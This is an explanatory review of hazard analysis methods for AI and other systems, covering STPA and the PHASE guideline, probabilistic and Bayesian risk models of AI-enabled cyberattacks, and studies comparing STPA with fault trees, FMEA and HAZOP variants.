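| Sepsis alert, using linear regression | A doctor makes the final decision | Discussions with the model's developers, and published research | Data, model development, use on the ward |
| Insulin dosing, using reinforcement learning | The software sets doses without a person's approval | Regular meetings over several months with two researchers | The device, design of the algorithm, patient care |
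| Text-to-image generation | An artist uses the system as a tool | Eight interviews, a workshop with 15 people, and published descriptions of such models | Training data, combining several models in a product, making a video |

The insulin system would be part of an artificial pancreas, in which a sensor measures the patient's glucose and a pump delivers insulin. Reinforcement learning would adjust the dose to the individual patient. The control diagram showed that the patient could not give information directly to the pump or the algorithm, so the system relied entirely on the glucose sensor. The loss scenarios included a broken sensor, a badly designed reward for the algorithm, and a sensor that took readings more or less often than expected.

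Many of the problems with the image generator were in the company that would build it. One team sets requirements for filtering harmful images out of the training data, and another builds the product. If the first team has a backlog of reviews, its requirements may arrive late, and the product team may use old filters. Tests of the finished model might reveal harmful images, but they would not show that the reviewers needed more time.

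The study reports counts of unsafe control actions for seven of the nine diagrams, totaling 97. The sepsis alert accounts for 33 of them: nine in data processing, twelve in model development and twelve in clinical use. Such totals depend partly on how finely the analyst divides the problems, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

Rismani led the analyses, her co-authors reviewed them, and she checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Experts can recognise unrealistic hazards, but the study had no independent list of hazards to show how many the analyses missed. Nobody repeated the analyses independently to see whether the results would match. For the sepsis alert, the analysis of clinical use relied on simulated use because the hospital was still running the system in shadow mode, so the scenarios about doctors' trust are predictions.

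### What PHASE changes

Rismani and colleagues used the case studies to develop a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). It keeps the four steps of STPA and adds advice specific to AI.

Under the guideline, analysts look for social harms, such as unfair treatment and breaches of privacy, as well as physical harm and poor performance. STPA already allowed analysts to count harm to anything people value as a loss, so this is more of a reminder than a new rule, but it is useful because an engineer used to aircraft might not think to include fairness. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) takes a similar approach to a system that shortlists job applicants, and gives loss of fairness as an example of an unacceptable loss.

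PHASE illustrates each step with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In one scenario, a judge misunderstands what the program needs and enters incorrect information. The program returns a score without any feedback on the quality of the information, so the judge has no reason to suspect a mistake. An audit of the program's accuracy on correct data would not reveal this problem.

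PHASE also notes that a part can change roles, as the sepsis alert does when its use becomes required. A hospital that expects to change its policy should therefore draw both diagrams in advance.

The third change deals with systems whose capabilities change after deployment. Retraining, software updates or wider use can make existing safeguards inadequate. For example, a hospital might retrain the sepsis model but keep the old alarm threshold, so that the ward gets ten alarms a day instead of three. Leveson and Thomas already list control algorithms that become inadequate over time, so Rismani and colleagues go too far in describing this kind of scenario as unique to AI. But AI developers retrain and update their models so often that the problem deserves separate attention.

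Rismani and colleagues recommend updating the analysis especially when the control diagram changes. Retraining the sepsis model would not change the diagram, which would still show the same doctor, alert and laboratory, so the hospital should also review the loss scenarios after retraining.

### What the boundary leaves out

The insulin case shows how much the results depend on the system boundary. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions within the device, and none of them directly involved social or ethical risks. When they analysed the design of the algorithm, they found that its training might leave out data from underrepresented groups, who could then receive the wrong doses. A manufacturer that analysed only the device could complete every step of STPA without discovering this risk.

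The diagram of the sepsis alert in clinical use leaves out nurses and parents to keep the analysis simple. The study covers the muted alarm in general terms by mentioning that clinicians might disable the alert. But without a nurse in the diagram, an analyst has little reason to ask whether the doctor would find out that a nurse had muted it. A nurse or parent may also be the first to notice that an infant is unwell.

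STPA is also limited because it describes relationships in terms of control and feedback. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not capture shared decisions or social influence very well. A junior doctor might hesitate to order a test because a senior colleague seems unconcerned, although nobody has given an instruction. An analyst can add this influence to the analysis, but STPA does not prompt for it.

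STPA also takes time and training. Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three analyses of the image generator, not counting the interviews and the workshop. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Introduction* that a course of about 40 hours makes people proficient. Most organisations could put this much time into a few important systems but not into every AI tool they use.

STPA can't show that a system is safe, even when a skilled team uses it. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) quotes a slide on which Leveson wrote that hazard analysis of any kind "cannot prove that no problems exist".

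### The dispute over likelihood

STPA gives no likelihoods, and Leveson considers this a strength. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she argues that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Historical data describe older systems, and people may start to use a system differently even if its design stays the same. Teams also need to decide where to focus early in development, before they have a detailed design to assess.

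Leveson adds that estimates tend to leave out whatever is hard to count. Engineers often have failure rates for standard hardware, but not for mistaken software requirements or confused operators. People also tend to judge an event unlikely if they can't easily think of a cause. A doctor who has never seen an alarm fail might rate a failure "rare" for that reason alone.

Leveson's main example is the Black Hawk military helicopter, whose official risk assessment rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable. The "improbable" rating relied on backup hardware and rigorous software development. But backup hardware does not help if it has the same design error, and rigorous programming does not correct a mistaken requirement. Leveson and her colleagues used STPA to find realistic ways for the supposedly improbable failures to occur.

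The example is a good argument against the reasoning behind that estimate, but a weaker one against estimating likelihood at all, because Leveson herself judges likelihood when she calls some of the scenarios her team found "relatively likely".

Leveson's other example is a naval vessel that went into service on the basis of its official risk assessment, without regard to an STPA of its positioning system. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. She writes that the accident sounds like one of the STPA scenarios. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a long list of scenarios may well include one that resembles a later accident. A single collision also cannot show that the official probability was wrong.

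Touzet and colleagues also argue for considering likelihood, because organisations have to set priorities. PHASE suggests that each unsafe control action usually has two to five loss scenarios. The 33 unsafe control actions for the sepsis alert would therefore have 66 to 165 scenarios, and a hospital could not deal with all of them at once.

Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to. This barely helps with the sepsis alert, because 11 of the 13 hazards in the study can lead to death or injury. The hospital could use the ranking to separate a privacy breach from a missed infection, but not to decide which cause of missed infections to address first.

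Leveson faced the same problem in a project for NASA, where engineers wanted to compare the safety of hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Instead of likelihood, her team assessed how well people could control each danger. Experts rated the cost and difficulty of possible safeguards as low, medium or high, and their effectiveness from 1 to 4. The team then combined these ratings with severity using weighted averages. This let the engineers rank the designs without accident data, but averaging ordinal scores is open to the same objection as multiplying them in a risk matrix.

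She has also proposed a simpler ranking with four levels of control, from strongest to weakest. The table applies it to the sepsis alert.

| Level of control | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Design can eliminate the cause | A separate "no signal" display prevents staff from mistaking a lost signal for a low score |
| 2. Design can make the cause less common or control it | A better fastening keeps more sensors in place |
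| 3. The system or its operators can detect the problem and limit the harm | A reminder tells the ward that the laboratory has not confirmed an order |
| 4. Only training and procedures are available | Doctors learn that a silent alert does not mean a healthy infant |

The hospital can use this ranking without data on how often the problems occur. The ranking also discourages managers from treating another training session as equal to a design change. The last example deserves particular attention because the only protection is doctors remembering what they learned.

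In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson goes further and describes risk in STAMP as depending on the power of the controls instead of on probability and severity. But strong controls do not always mean fewer accidents. Suppose the laboratory fails to receive 100 orders a year and an automatic reminder catches 99 of them, so one goes unnoticed each year. Suppose also that a power cut disables the alert once every ten years, leaving staff to rely on their training, which works half the time, so one outage goes unnoticed every 20 years. Leveson's ranking would put the power cut first, although lost orders go unnoticed 20 times as often.

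Leveson acknowledges that her approach assumes a link between the strength of controls and likelihood. She considers this better than making up probabilities, but accepts calculating them for some hardware failures. The hospital could extend that exception to anything it can count, such as how often the laboratory fails to receive orders, which it could find by checking a few months of records. It has no similar record of how often doctors feel reassured by a silent alert, so the strength of the available controls may be its best guide to how likely that is.

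## Probabilistic risk models

A probabilistic risk model estimates risk by giving each step of a scenario a probability or an amount and combining these values. The analyst bases them partly on records and partly on specialists' opinions. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model can use this method to estimate how much harm criminals would do with it, because nobody can count attacks carried out with AI the way a hospital can count lost laboratory orders.

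The research organisation SaferAI has made one of the most detailed attempts to build probabilistic risk models for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps: choose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators of AI ability such as test scores, ask experts how that ability would change the factors, and combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), by much of the same team, applies the method to cyberattacks.

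### A scenario as a formula

For attacks by people, the method multiplies four factors:

$$\text{annual harm}=\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor}\times\text{probability of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. With AI, 120 groups make 15 attempts each and 3% succeed, while the damage per success stays the same.

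$$\text{Without AI: }100\times10\times0.02\times\$200{,}000=\$4\text{ million}$$

$$\text{With AI: }120\times15\times0.03\times\$200{,}000=\$10.8\text{ million}$$

Together, these modest changes multiply the harm by 2.7. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When the factors are simply multiplied, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. Here, the extra groups account for about 18% of the rise, and the extra attempts and the higher success rate account for about 41% each.

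Knowing the shares helps in choosing a remedy, because arrests reduce the number of groups while better defences reduce the success rate. If companies cut the success rate back to 2%, annual harm would fall to $7.2 million.

The calculation assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues assumed this because people keep finding ways round developers' safeguards, and they suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. That factor should apply only to the extra $6.8 million, since attackers without AI would still do the original $4 million of damage. If safeguards removed half the increase, annual harm would be about $7.4 million.

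### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Their categories allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks, far too many to model, so they prefer attacks that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. The cyber study has nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state unit that steals missile designs. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI helps attackers take on bigger targets.

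The preference for common attacks could exclude new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept this because they look only 12 months ahead and expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary crime but less so for catastrophes, which may come from something that has never happened before.

The analysts estimate an attack's probability of success by splitting it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. The attacker must succeed at every step the analysts include, so experts estimate the chance of each step given success at the one before, and the analysts multiply the results. Ten steps with a 90% chance each would give an attack a 35% chance overall.

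Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most, but they commit the analyst to one route when a real attacker could take another. Experts may also picture different routes, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

### Estimating the risk without AI

One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and in this scenario the attackers also threaten to publish stolen data. Murray and colleagues estimated the factors as follows:

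| Factor | Best estimate | Main source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | An assumed 700 users of rented ransomware, narrowed down by skill, target and technique |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | The product of the steps |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | About $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't |

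Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. The researchers checked the ransom part by scaling it up to all such criminals, which gave roughly $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported $813 million in payments for 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms are only about a fifth of the damage in the model.

The individual factors are much less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers considered anything from 1 to 40 groups plausible, and that range alone would make the highest estimate of harm 40 times the lowest.

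### From a test score to a change in risk

The analysts next need an indicator of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. AI systems still failed many of the tasks, so the scores could rise as the systems improved.

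Neither benchmark tests how well a model persuades people, although phishing and ransom negotiations depend on persuasion. The researchers used Cybench for the negotiations because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the files, but they acknowledge that it is a poor fit.

Turning a score into an ability level also loses information. The best AI system the researchers knew of on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to do only the 14 easiest tasks. This credits the system with easy tasks it had failed and ignores three hard ones it had solved, though an attacker might need help with only one hard task.

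The link between AI ability and crime then comes from expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining estimates from specialists. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI system that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how many groups would attack, how often, and with what success if criminals had full access to the system.

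Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered only ransomware against smaller companies. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the experts' reasons, and the experts revised their estimates. This is a form of the Delphi method. With ten factors and five levels of ability, one round could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

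That workload makes it hard to repeat the exercise for every scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts with different backgrounds and asked for an estimate from each expert's point of view. A human cybersecurity expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### From single figures to ranges

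The last step combines the estimates and their uncertainty by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. These ranges are for the invented example with AI:

| Factor | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 120 | 60 to 240 |
| Attempts per actor | 15 | 5 to 45 |
| Probability of success | 3% | 1% to 9% |
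| Damage per success | $200,000 | $50,000 to $800,000 |

If the factors vary independently, and each is as likely to be half its best guess as double it (a lognormal distribution), then half the results fall below $10.8 million, and 90% fall between about $1.2 million and $97 million. The average is about $26 million, because the highest results raise it far more than the lowest ones reduce it. Multiplying only the best guesses would therefore underestimate the average harm by more than half.

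An analyst could now report about a one-in-eight chance that expected harm exceeds $50 million a year, and a regulator could compare that probability with a limit. However, the simulation describes uncertainty about the long-run yearly average. Losses in a particular year could be far higher or lower than that average, even if the experts had estimated every factor perfectly.

Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks with a small chance of enormous damage. Suppose that one successful attack in 10,000 costs $10 billion. With 54 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once in 185 years, but it would add $1 million to the average damage per success and raise expected annual harm from $10.8 million to $64.8 million. An expert who thinks about typical attacks could easily leave it out, so the researchers recommend modelling extreme events separately.

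In their own simulation, unlike the invented one, the computer takes all the values for each run from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore stays pessimistic throughout the run, and the differences between experts don't average out.

### What the nine cyber models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found more expected harm with the AI of October 2025 than without it. These results use the language model's estimates, even for smaller companies, where human estimates were also available. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI can already help write personal emails and gather information about victims.

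No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest factor, partly because more attacks bring more attention from the police. The researchers also found no clear sign that AI was moving ransomware groups towards larger companies. The results for power companies were mixed.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the estimated risk fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the model's uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those the researchers had used for the risk without AI. This removed some of the highest values and lowered the average. In the invented example, replacing every range with its best guess would cut the average from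 $26 million to $10.8 million without changing any best guess. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

For ransomware against smaller companies, the researchers could compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if the estimates of actors, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. The increase in total risk was much larger with the human estimates, in some comparisons by more than ten times.

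Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, and both sets contained mistakes. One human expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. The language model sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although it had been told that the system could also solve all the easier ones.

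The final ranges were very wide. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely annual harm from ransomware against smaller companies was about $103 million, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The top is about 200 times the bottom, and the language model had produced these estimates with less variation than the human experts. (The $103 million looks almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the figures aren't comparable. The earlier one is a simple product of best estimates, and the later one is the peak of a lopsided distribution.)

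Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more suitable for comparisons, such as judging which attacks or steps deserve attention first. Even comparisons need some care, because the narrowed ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

AI abilities have also improved since October 2025. The top scores in the study were 55% on a subset of Cybench tasks and 12.5% on BountyBench. Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could build working attacks on a hardened browser. The study also includes a setting for AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, which is probably closer to present conditions. In that setting, the most likely harm from ransomware against smaller companies is $196 million a year, and the upper end of the range is $2.9 billion. But these figures come from estimates about AI that did not yet exist.

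### Wide bands and a longer list of hazards

SaferAI's method quantifies only the dangers that someone has chosen as scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aerospace, put more of their effort into finding hazards.

In the version for AI, the assessor works through a structured list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow, and the parts of society it could affect. Both skill and incompetence can be hazardous, since a model that is good at programming could write attack code and one that is bad at it could introduce a fault into a hospital's alarm software. The assessor traces paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features of the system that would make them possible.

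The assessor then places likelihood and severity in wide bands that rise by orders of magnitude, and writes down the evidence and assumptions. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

$$P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

A spreadsheet tool collects the results in a "report card" for the whole system.

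Probability bands are easier to defend than single figures when there is no record of similar events. An expert may have no good reason to give an unprecedented event a 3% chance, but still have reasons to put it between 1% and 10%. The list also helps assessors find dangers missing from crime statistics, though Murray and colleagues object that this wider search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

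Bands are less useful for measuring change. In the invented example, a band from $2 million to $20 million would hide the rise from $4 million to $10.8 million. A developer who wanted to know whether a new model or safeguard had made a difference would need SaferAI's finer estimates.

Wide bands can also give a false impression of certainty. If the assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000, and placing it in a single tenfold band would overstate what the assessor knows. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to track uncertainty along each path, which should prevent this if they do it consistently.

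### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected events. For each event, a table gives its probability under every combination of the events that directly influence it. SaferAI's method uses a simple network to combine its factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using larger networks to decide when new evidence has pushed a risk past an agreed limit.

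The case study breaks phishing down into parts that someone can measure or monitor, such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and personalise them, how much of the work is automated and how defenders respond.

A small invented network shows how the updating works. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals are using AI widely for phishing. Losses will exceed a regulator's limit with 50% probability if they are, and with 10% probability if they are not. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is

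$$0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.1=0.22$$

Banks then report a sharp rise in successful phishing. The analyst had given such a report an 80% chance if AI use is widespread and a 20% chance if it is not. Bayes' rule raises the probability of widespread use from 30% to 63%:

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.63$$

The chance of exceeding the limit becomes $0.63\times0.5+0.37\times0.1$, or about 35%. If the regulator had decided to demand an audit at 30%, this report would trigger one. The analyst could make the update in minutes, without interviewing the experts again.

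Cybercrime changes so quickly that an estimate made at the start of 2025 of how much skill an attacker needed would have been out of date by the end of the year. Jackson and colleagues recount that early that year a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them, while still directing much of the operation. By November, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

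Bayesian networks handle changing evidence and defenders' responses better than SaferAI's cyber models, which include little about how defenders would adapt. SaferAI's models give more detail about a particular attack and its financial cost. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes several limits of Bayesian networks. The networks cannot contain loops, such as an increase in phishing that leads to better filters, which then reduce phishing, unless the analyst adds a copy of the network for each time period. Their probability tables can also become very large. An event with ten yes-or-no influences requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, or a rule that simplifies the table.

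### Independence, scarce data and validation

That workshop paper, published in September 2026, draws on a meeting of 22 experts. Murray, Wisakanto and Jackson are among its co-authors, so many of its objections come from people who build these models.

Most current models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is unexpectedly good at writing malware will probably also be unexpectedly good at hiding it. The number of possible links between factors grows much faster than the number of factors. A model with $n$ factors has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five factors have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

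SaferAI's models account for some dependence, since each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. But they leave out other links, including the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often. Dependence between factors can greatly increase the uncertainty. In the invented example, the 90% range ran from $1.2 million to $97 million with independent factors, but it would run from $150,000 to $778 million if all four best guesses were wrong in the same direction. The right range is probably somewhere between these two, and the analyst would need evidence about how the factors are linked to say where. That evidence is rarely available, so Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical case for using few factors.

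Even the individual factors rest on little data. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims hide attacks. Records of software flaws usually don't show whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of crime, analysts will find it harder to estimate what the risk would have been without it. Analysts therefore depend heavily on elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues consider the proper use and limits of elicitation for frontier AI underexplored. Using language models as estimators adds a circularity problem, because the analyst relies on AI to judge the danger of AI.

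Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. A hospital that expected about two untreated infections a year with its sepsis alert could tell from its records within a few years whether that estimate was far too low. There is no such record for AI-enabled catastrophes, and a model of them is meant to help people prevent the events that would test it.

Analysts can still test parts of a model. In one test, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The test shows that a reviewer can catch false figures, but it involved only one person and can't show whether the other nine probabilities were right. A stronger test would be to publish a prediction before a trial in which some participants have AI and others don't. Security companies could also look for predicted effects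 in their own records. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can do all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will increase substantially, enough for these companies to notice.

The choice of scenarios limits what a regulator can conclude, even from a good model. Nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and workshop participants suggested treating such results as lower bounds. A regulator can conclude that the risk is too high if the lower bound is above the acceptable limit, but can conclude little if it is below, because the missing scenarios could raise the total above the limit.

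### Explicit numbers and false precision

The best reply to these objections is that estimates in words have the same weaknesses but make them harder to notice. Two experts who both call an attack "likely" may have very different probabilities in mind. If they give numbers, they can see that they disagree and ask why.

In SaferAI's Delphi study, some experts doubted that AI would bring many new groups into ransomware, because the main barrier is getting accepted by an existing gang. One gang, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, but critics replied that victims would not take an unknown group's threats seriously. Counting new ransomware groups might settle this disagreement, but better hacking benchmarks would not.

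Explicit numbers also let outsiders check whether a model is internally consistent, which they could not do with a rating of "high". One of the three calculations of attempts per group, which gave 350, assumed that a ten-person group succeeds about 35 times a year. The finished model uses 200 attempts and a 6.4% chance of success, which gives about 13 successes. Murray and colleagues explain how they chose 200, but a reader can ask whether the number of attempts is too low, the success rate is too low or the figure for past attacks is too optimistic.

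People may remember a model's estimate without its range. In the cyber study, for example, one table gives the most likely harm from ransomware to a hundredth of a cent, although the 90% range spans a factor of 200. Extra detail in a model can make this problem worse. Workshop participants worried that complex models give a false sense of accuracy when small changes in poorly supported inputs can change the answer.

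Rounding helps, and so does asking whether a decision would change anywhere in the range. In the invented example, a safeguard that lowers the success rate from 3% to 2% prevents a third of the harm. If it costs $100,000 a year, it is worth buying even near the bottom of the range, where it would save about $400,000, so the decision doesn't require a better estimate.

If the safeguard costs $5 million, the answer is less clear. It would save $3.6 million at the middle estimate and nearly $9 million on average, so the decision depends on the rare, expensive outcomes that the experts know least about. Damage per success has the widest range of the four factors and contributes about 40% of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The analyst should therefore look for better figures on damage before spending more time on the number of criminal groups.

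Comparing several models can also help. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of annual harm and still rank safeguards in the same order. The shared ranking is useful to someone with a limited budget, provided the models don't share a mistaken assumption.

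## What comparisons of the methods have found

An analyst can directly compare the results of two probabilistic models of the same risk because both estimate an amount of harm. A fault tree, an FMEA table and an STPA of the same system have no common unit, so researchers who compare them have to choose something to measure, such as safety requirements, hours spent or the opinions of the people who did the work, and that choice can determine which method looks best.

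### A controlled experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart on the same three systems: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They recruited 21 students, mostly at master's level, who knew something about embedded software but had little experience of safety analysis.

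The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, so no method always had the strongest group or the easiest system. After two hours of training in a method, a group had two hours to analyse a system and agree on safety requirements for its software. For the train, one requirement might be that the controller must never open the doors between stations.

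Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the share of a system's requirements that came from each method. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input, wrong output and missing feedback, and counted how many types each method covered. They published a mean, a median and a standard deviation for each method. With only three results per method, those figures are enough to calculate the individual results, which this table lists from lowest to highest.

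| Method | Share of requirements | Share of types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 18%, 21%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 60% | 80, 86, 98 |
| FMEA | 30%, 32%, 36% | 50%, 60%, 80% | 90, 93, 99 |
| STPA | 40%, 45%, 47% | 60%, 70%, 80% | 112, 115, 120 |

STPA produced the longest list for every system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found its lead statistically significant over both FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001). Those p-values seem to overstate the evidence, because 21 students produced only nine lists. If the three methods were equally good, STPA would come first on all three systems by chance about once in 27 experiments. That is fairly good evidence of a difference, but a single repeat of the experiment could change that conclusion.

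Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find. The three methods' shares add up to 100% for each system, which can happen only if no two groups wrote down the same requirement or if the researchers counted a repeated requirement once for each method that found it. The second is far more likely, because three groups looking at the same train door would surely have had some of the same ideas. The figures therefore measure how long each method's list was. They can't show how many requirements only STPA found, or how many all three methods missed.

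The coverage of types better shows what each method overlooks. Even STPA, which did best on average, missed about 30% of the types in the study. The methods' results also overlapped. One FMEA list covered as many types as the best STPA list, and one fault tree covered as many as the worst STPA list.

The scoring may have helped STPA a little. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took part of their list of requirement types from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA, and STPA prompts analysts to look for problems such as missing feedback. Fault trees were at a disadvantage because a tree works back from a single unwanted event, and the researchers were counting requirements of every type. The researchers also published XSTAMPP, a software platform for analyses like STPA, in the same year. But the students didn't know what the researchers expected to find, which removes one source of bias.

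STPA took 23% longer than FMEA on average and 32% longer than fault trees, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that the older methods are more efficient. But STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA, so it yielded slightly more requirements per hour. One STPA group used the full two hours and might have found more with extra time.

The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. But they had only just learned the methods, and an engineer with ten years of FMEA experience might get much more out of an FMEA than they did. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner accept this and planned to repeat the comparison with experts in industry.

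### What one method finds and another misses

In 2014, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the standard aviation safety process, which includes fault trees and FMEA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA revealed hazards that the standard process had left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This result is plausible because Leveson developed STPA to find such hazards, but it would be stronger evidence if a team with no stake in the method had obtained it.

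*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* records more clearly which method led to which results. The robot has two arms that hold patients who lack the upper-body strength to stay in position for a breast X-ray, since staff can't hold them because of the radiation. The researchers, who included a radiographer, divided the procedure into eight stages and applied the five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) of SHARD, the HAZOP variant for software, to each. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by patients and radiographers.

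The project began with 19 requirements for the robot. The researchers revised all of them after the two analyses, added eight more, and noted which method had prompted each change:

| Prompted by | Revised requirements | New requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

Only SHARD led to a rule that the robot must move into a low-force posture after a fault. Only STPA led to a rule that everyone must be able to see, at each stage, whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next one. Both methods led the team to lock the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, and the patient and radiographer have agreed to go ahead.

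Of the 27 changes, 13 came only from SHARD and seven only from STPA, which supports doing both analyses when a team divides the work as the researchers did. They limited STPA to mistakes by users and deliberately left out the technical faults that SHARD had already covered. A full STPA would also have examined the robot's own controllers and would probably have produced some of the same rules as SHARD, so these counts don't show that each method generally misses most of what the other finds.

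In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2022) compared four methods on automatic emergency braking for cars. Three were familiar from other studies. The fourth, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. Sun, Li and Zio used a different standard from the other studies, judging the methods with a theory that researchers normally use to explain why people adopt a new technology, based on factors such as how useful it seems and how much effort it takes. Acceptance matters in practice because engineers are unlikely to use a method they dislike, but a popular method can still miss hazards, which this standard wouldn't reveal.

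### Google's experience with STPA

Google has the most practical experience using STPA on software, having first used the method in 2020. Its site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running, wanted to find problems that arise when every component works as designed. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) illustrates such a problem with an outage from 2021.

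One of Google's programs automatically lowered the computing quota of any service that kept using less than its share. The program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what that service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it sent no warning that the change was coming. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

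An STPA of this program starts with an obvious unsafe control action, lowering a quota below what a service needs. The analyst then asks how that could happen, including through wrong feedback. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say this scenario "quickly jumped out" because calculating current usage was so complicated. Engineers had put a lot of work into the rule for adjusting quotas and much less into checking the measurements behind it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say whether this analysis came before the outage or after it, when the engineers would already have known where to look.

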